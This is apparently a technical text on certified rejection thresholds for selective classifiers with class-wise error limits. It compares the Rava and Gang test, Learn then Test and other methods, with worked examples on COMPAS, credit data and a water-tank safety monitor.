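### Why meeting the limits on the calibration data is not enough

A simple way to set the thresholds is to try every pair on the calibration set and, among those that meet both limits there, choose the pair with the fewest rejections. Ndaoud and colleagues describe such an algorithm and state that it does not guarantee that the limits will hold on new cases.

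The search favours pairs that happened to do well on the calibration set. A pair that only just meets a limit there has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on new cases. If this holds independently for both classes, the pair will exceed at least one limit about 75% of the time. In simulations by Rava and Gang with limits of 10% and two classes that each followed a bell curve, the algorithm exceeded at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were.

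Ndaoud and colleagues encountered the same problem with real data on 6,172 defendants in Florida. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the records to study COMPAS, a tool that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. With both limits at 5%, the thresholds left about 98% of people unclassified, yet the error rates on held-out cases averaged 9.6% and 12.1%. The calibration set had about 1,540 people, so at that rejection rate only about 30 were classified. With so few, a single error determines whether a pair of thresholds appears to meet the limits.

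Class-wise conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because its level $\varepsilon$ is not the error rate among the answers. Suppose that, for dangerous states, the region leaves out the true label 5% of the time, contains exactly one label 20% of the time, and is never empty. The monitor then misses a quarter of the dangerous states it answers, by the formula from Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues applied within this class.

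### A test for every pair of thresholds

Hanczar and Dougherty proposed minimising rejections under a selective limit for each class in 2008, but without a statistical guarantee. Rava and Gang supplied one in 2026. Their procedure works with a score from any classifier:

1. Train the score on one part of the data and keep a separate calibration set.
2. Form every pair of thresholds $\ell\le u$ from the calibration scores. A pair answers negative up to $\ell$, answers positive above $u$, and rejects in between.
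3. For each pair, count the errors and correct answers among the truly positive calibration cases, and do the same for the truly negative ones. Test whether each set of counts is strong evidence that the true error rate is below its limit.
4. Among the pairs that pass both tests, find the highest $\ell$ and the lowest $u$, and use these two thresholds together.

If the two thresholds cross, a single threshold is enough and the rule answers every case. If no pair passes, the rule rejects everything.

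For a class with $e$ errors, $k$ correct answers and a limit of $\alpha$, the test statistic is

$$B=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha\frac{r^e(1-r)^k}{\alpha^e(1-\alpha)^k}\,dr.$$

For each error rate $r$ below the limit $\alpha$, the expression inside the integral is the probability of the counts at $r$ divided by their probability at $\alpha$. $B$ is the average of these ratios, so a large value is evidence that the true rate is below the limit. With a limit of 10%, $B$ is 37.9 if all 50 answers are correct and 6.6 if one of them is wrong.

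The critical value that $B$ must exceed depends on the limit, the number of calibration cases in the class, and the risk of failure the designer accepts. For a total risk of 5%, each class has a risk of about 2.5%, since $0.975^2\approx0.95$. The critical value is then always below 39.5.

The thresholds in step 4 can come from two different pairs, but their combination always passes too. Misses depend only on $\ell$, so lowering $u$ in the pair that supplied the highest $\ell$ cannot add misses. It can only add correct answers for positive cases, which strengthens the evidence for that class. The same argument works for negative cases with the two thresholds exchanged. The combined rule therefore answers every case that any passing pair would answer.

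Testing thousands of pairs would normally let some bad ones pass by luck. To limit this risk, Rava and Gang link all the pairs to one imaginary sequence of coin tosses for each class, in which each toss is an error with probability $\alpha$. They prove that any pair whose true error rate is above the limit makes at least as many calibration errors as the sequence contains after the same number of tosses. A bad pair can therefore pass only if the sequence has few enough errors at some point. They calculate the exact probability of this, which does not increase when more pairs are tested.

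With a probability of at least 95%, the calibration set therefore leads to thresholds that keep both selective error rates within their limits. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score, although a poor score leads to more rejections.

### How many labelled cases the guarantee needs

Even a perfect classifier needs a minimum number of calibration cases in each class before any pair can pass. With a risk of $\eta$ for the class, the minimum is

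$$n\ge\frac{\ln\eta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Limit on the selective error rate | Calibration cases needed in that class, at best |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 5% | 72 |
| 2% | 182 |
| 1% | 366 |
| 0.1% | 3,675 |

This kind of guarantee is much easier to obtain than a guarantee on the detection rate because it requires examples of the class rather than examples of errors. The network's false negatives are so rare that a designer would need more than eight days of labelling to show that a water-tank rule accepts at most 1% of them. Showing that the monitor misses at most 0.1% of the dangerous states it answers requires at least 3,675 dangerous states. If half of the random states were dangerous, the exact checker could label enough of them in about five hours.

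Real classifiers need more data than this, because they make some errors and the rule rejects some calibration cases. The two guarantees also concern different things. If the network makes very few errors, a monitor can miss fewer than 0.1% of the dangerous states it doesn't reject, even if its rejection rule catches few of the network's errors.

### Learn then Test and the price in rejected cases

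*Learn then Test* (2021), an older method, can also guarantee both limits. It calculates a p-value for each candidate threshold, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be if that threshold broke the limit. It then corrects for the number of candidates, so that the chance of accepting any bad threshold stays below a chosen level. Its example with a reject option limits the pooled error of an image classifier.

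Rava and Gang adapted the method to two limits by giving each pair of thresholds the larger of its two p-values. They tried two corrections. Holm's correction covers every pair but makes the first test stricter in proportion to the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs and a total risk of 5%, the smallest p-value must be 0.00005 or less for any pair to pass. Fixed-order testing avoids this penalty by using the training data to rank the pairs in advance, testing each in turn at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure.

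The table shows the average share of cases that each method left unanswered.

| Data and limits | Rava and Gang | Fixed order | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves 2 apart, 10% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Bell curves 3 apart, 10% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Rings 1 apart, 10% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| COMPAS, 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| COMPAS, 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| COMPAS, 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
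| Credit-card defaults, 20% | 58.7% | 100% | 64.2% |

On the bell-curve data, fixed-order testing did as well as the new method. The classifier suited the data, so the training set ranked the pairs reliably. In the ring data, the cases of one class surround those of the other, and the classifier had only 200 training examples. Its training errors underestimated its true error rates, and the ranking often put a failing pair near the front, which ended the search. In the credit-card data, the first pair failed in all 1,000 random splits, so fixed-order testing answered no cases.

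An ideal rule based on the true distributions would reject 19.4% of cases with the bell curves 2 apart, and none with the curves 3 apart. In the first setting, guaranteeing the limits with 500 calibration cases in each class therefore raised the rejection rate by nearly 23 percentage points. The theoretical bound on this increase is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration cases in the smaller class, so halving the bound takes somewhat more than four times as many cases.

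Part of the drawback comes from excess caution. Rava and Gang accepted a 5% risk of exceeding a limit, but in runs using normal distributions, their method exceeded one at most 0.5% of the time. The guarantee covers every pair that could pass, including many the method would never select.

When the score is weak, the method can leave many people without an answer, as the COMPAS results show. The score came from a logistic regression on three variables (age, number of earlier offences and the COMPAS risk score), and the calibration set had 4,000 people. Limiting errors to 25% of the people in each class left almost two thirds of people without an answer. With limits of 20%, the method gave nobody an answer in 570 of the 1,000 random splits. Where it did answer, the limits held up well. With limits of 25%, both error rates on the held-out data were below 24.7% in 95% of splits.

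Strict limits were also impractical for credit-card defaults, even with 10,000 calibration cases. With limits of 10%, the method rejected 99.94% of clients, and with limits of 5% it rejected all of them. Such a result shows that the score cannot support the guarantee. Choosing thresholds on the calibration data alone would have hidden this from the designer.

A designer with a fixed number of reviewers might also want a guarantee on the share of cases the rule will answer. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies that share together with the selective risk and a lower bound on the rule's usefulness. Like Holm's correction, the method becomes more conservative as it searches more thresholds.

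### Limits over all the cases of a class

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, by Mohammadreza Kalan, Yuyang Deng and Sanaz Hamidi, calculates each class's error rate over all cases of that class, including rejected ones. Its method learns one region of cases that could be positive and another of cases that could be negative, and rejects cases that fall in both. This trains the classifier and the rejection rule together, instead of setting thresholds on the scores of an already trained classifier.

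The theory mainly assumes that at least one available pair of regions satisfies both limits and that the regions come from a family with a finite VC dimension $d$. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is by the largest number of points it can divide into two classes in every possible way. Kalan and colleagues prove that, with $n$ training examples, their method's rejection rate exceeds that of the best pair in the family by at most about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than about $\sqrt{d/n}$ on every problem. A more flexible family may contain a better rule, but finding it takes more data.

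In this result, the true error rates can exceed their limits by a margin that shrinks as the data grow. Kalan and colleagues show why some leeway is unavoidable by constructing a problem in which the best rule is exactly at both limits and rejects nothing, while every rule strictly below the limits rejects everything. The method of Rava and Gang has the same difficulty in an extreme case. If a score is useless and both limits are 50%, a single cut can meet them exactly, but their method almost always rejects every case because no pair of cuts is clearly below the limits.

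Kalan and colleagues can remove the leeway with a random choice. Suppose the limit for a class is 5% and the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The method then replaces that class's region, with probability one sixth, with one that contains every case, so it makes no errors on the class. This lowers the average error rate to $\tfrac56\times6\%=5\%$. But if the designer makes the random choice only once, the installed monitor has a five in six chance of keeping the 6% error rate. Making the choice again for every case would give a single monitor the 5% rate.

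For a safety limit that has to hold for one particular monitor, the guarantee from Rava and Gang is more useful than the bounds from Kalan and colleagues. It applies to the thresholds the designer installs, and a computer can calculate its critical values. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they show how the error margin shrinks with more data but not how large it is for a given calibration set.

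### Changes that break the guarantee

The guarantee from Rava and Gang still holds when the frequency of each class changes, because each selective rate depends only on cases within one class. If dangerous cases became half as common in the worked example, the pair's selective rates would remain at 1.0% and 0.5%. The share of its alarms that are false would rise from 5% to about 10%, so a limit on that share would no longer hold.

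This is convenient when dangerous states are rare, because a designer can still calibrate on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, as long as the sampling does not favour particular kinds of dangerous state. Active learning does favour particular kinds, so the guarantee does not hold if the calibration set includes states chosen that way.

The guarantee also fails if the distribution of cases within a class changes. In the water tanks, a worn valve could lead to dangerous states that the calibration set hardly covers. Even without a fault, a working plant visits some states far more often than they appear in a random sample. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the calibration states came from, so for a running plant the designer needs to calibrate on states sampled from its operation.

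The designer must also fix the score and both limits before looking at the calibration results. If the designer tries several classifiers or limits on the same calibration set and keeps the most attractive combination, that combination may again look good only by chance, and the proof does not cover this case.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often such limits fail. The rules they tested limit the share of errors among accepted cases, not a separate rate for each true class. Their uncertified rule chose the threshold that just met the limit on the calibration data. With 200 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, it broke the limit in 49% to 73% of trials on artificial data. On real machine recordings and on images, both real and AI-generated, it broke the limit in up to 68% of random splits.

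Certified rules require a confidence bound on the error rate to be below the limit. They almost never failed when the calibration and test cases came from the same mixture. On the real data, they exceeded the limit in 2 of 3,000 runs. Zhou and Wang then divided artificial data into six groups with different characteristics, calibrated the rules on three groups and tested them on the other three. The rules exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of these trials, although the accepted risk was 10%.

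A few difficult groups caused most of the failures. In the image test, the detector had to recognise pictures from generators that were absent from the calibration set. It ranked a fake above a real image 98% of the time for the easiest of the seven generators, but only 69% of the time for the hardest. With a limit of 20%, one certified rule never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. In the machine recordings, nearly all the failures occurred when the test included valves but the calibration set did not.

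Separate limits for each true class would not have prevented these failures. Pictures from an unfamiliar generator are still fakes, but they look different from the fakes in the calibration set, and a class-wise guarantee does not cover that kind of change. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues that a rejection rule for high-stakes use has to handle together both ordinary errors and those caused by such shifts, though researchers have mostly studied them separately.

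Zhou and Wang tried a cautious remedy that calculates a threshold for each calibration group and applies the strictest to all cases. In the artificial data with a limit of 10%, one certified rule then failed in 1% of trials instead of 27%. However, it answered only 2% of cases, down from 62%, because each group had few calibration cases and the hardest group determined the threshold for all the others. The remedy also has no guarantee for a new group harder than any in the calibration set.
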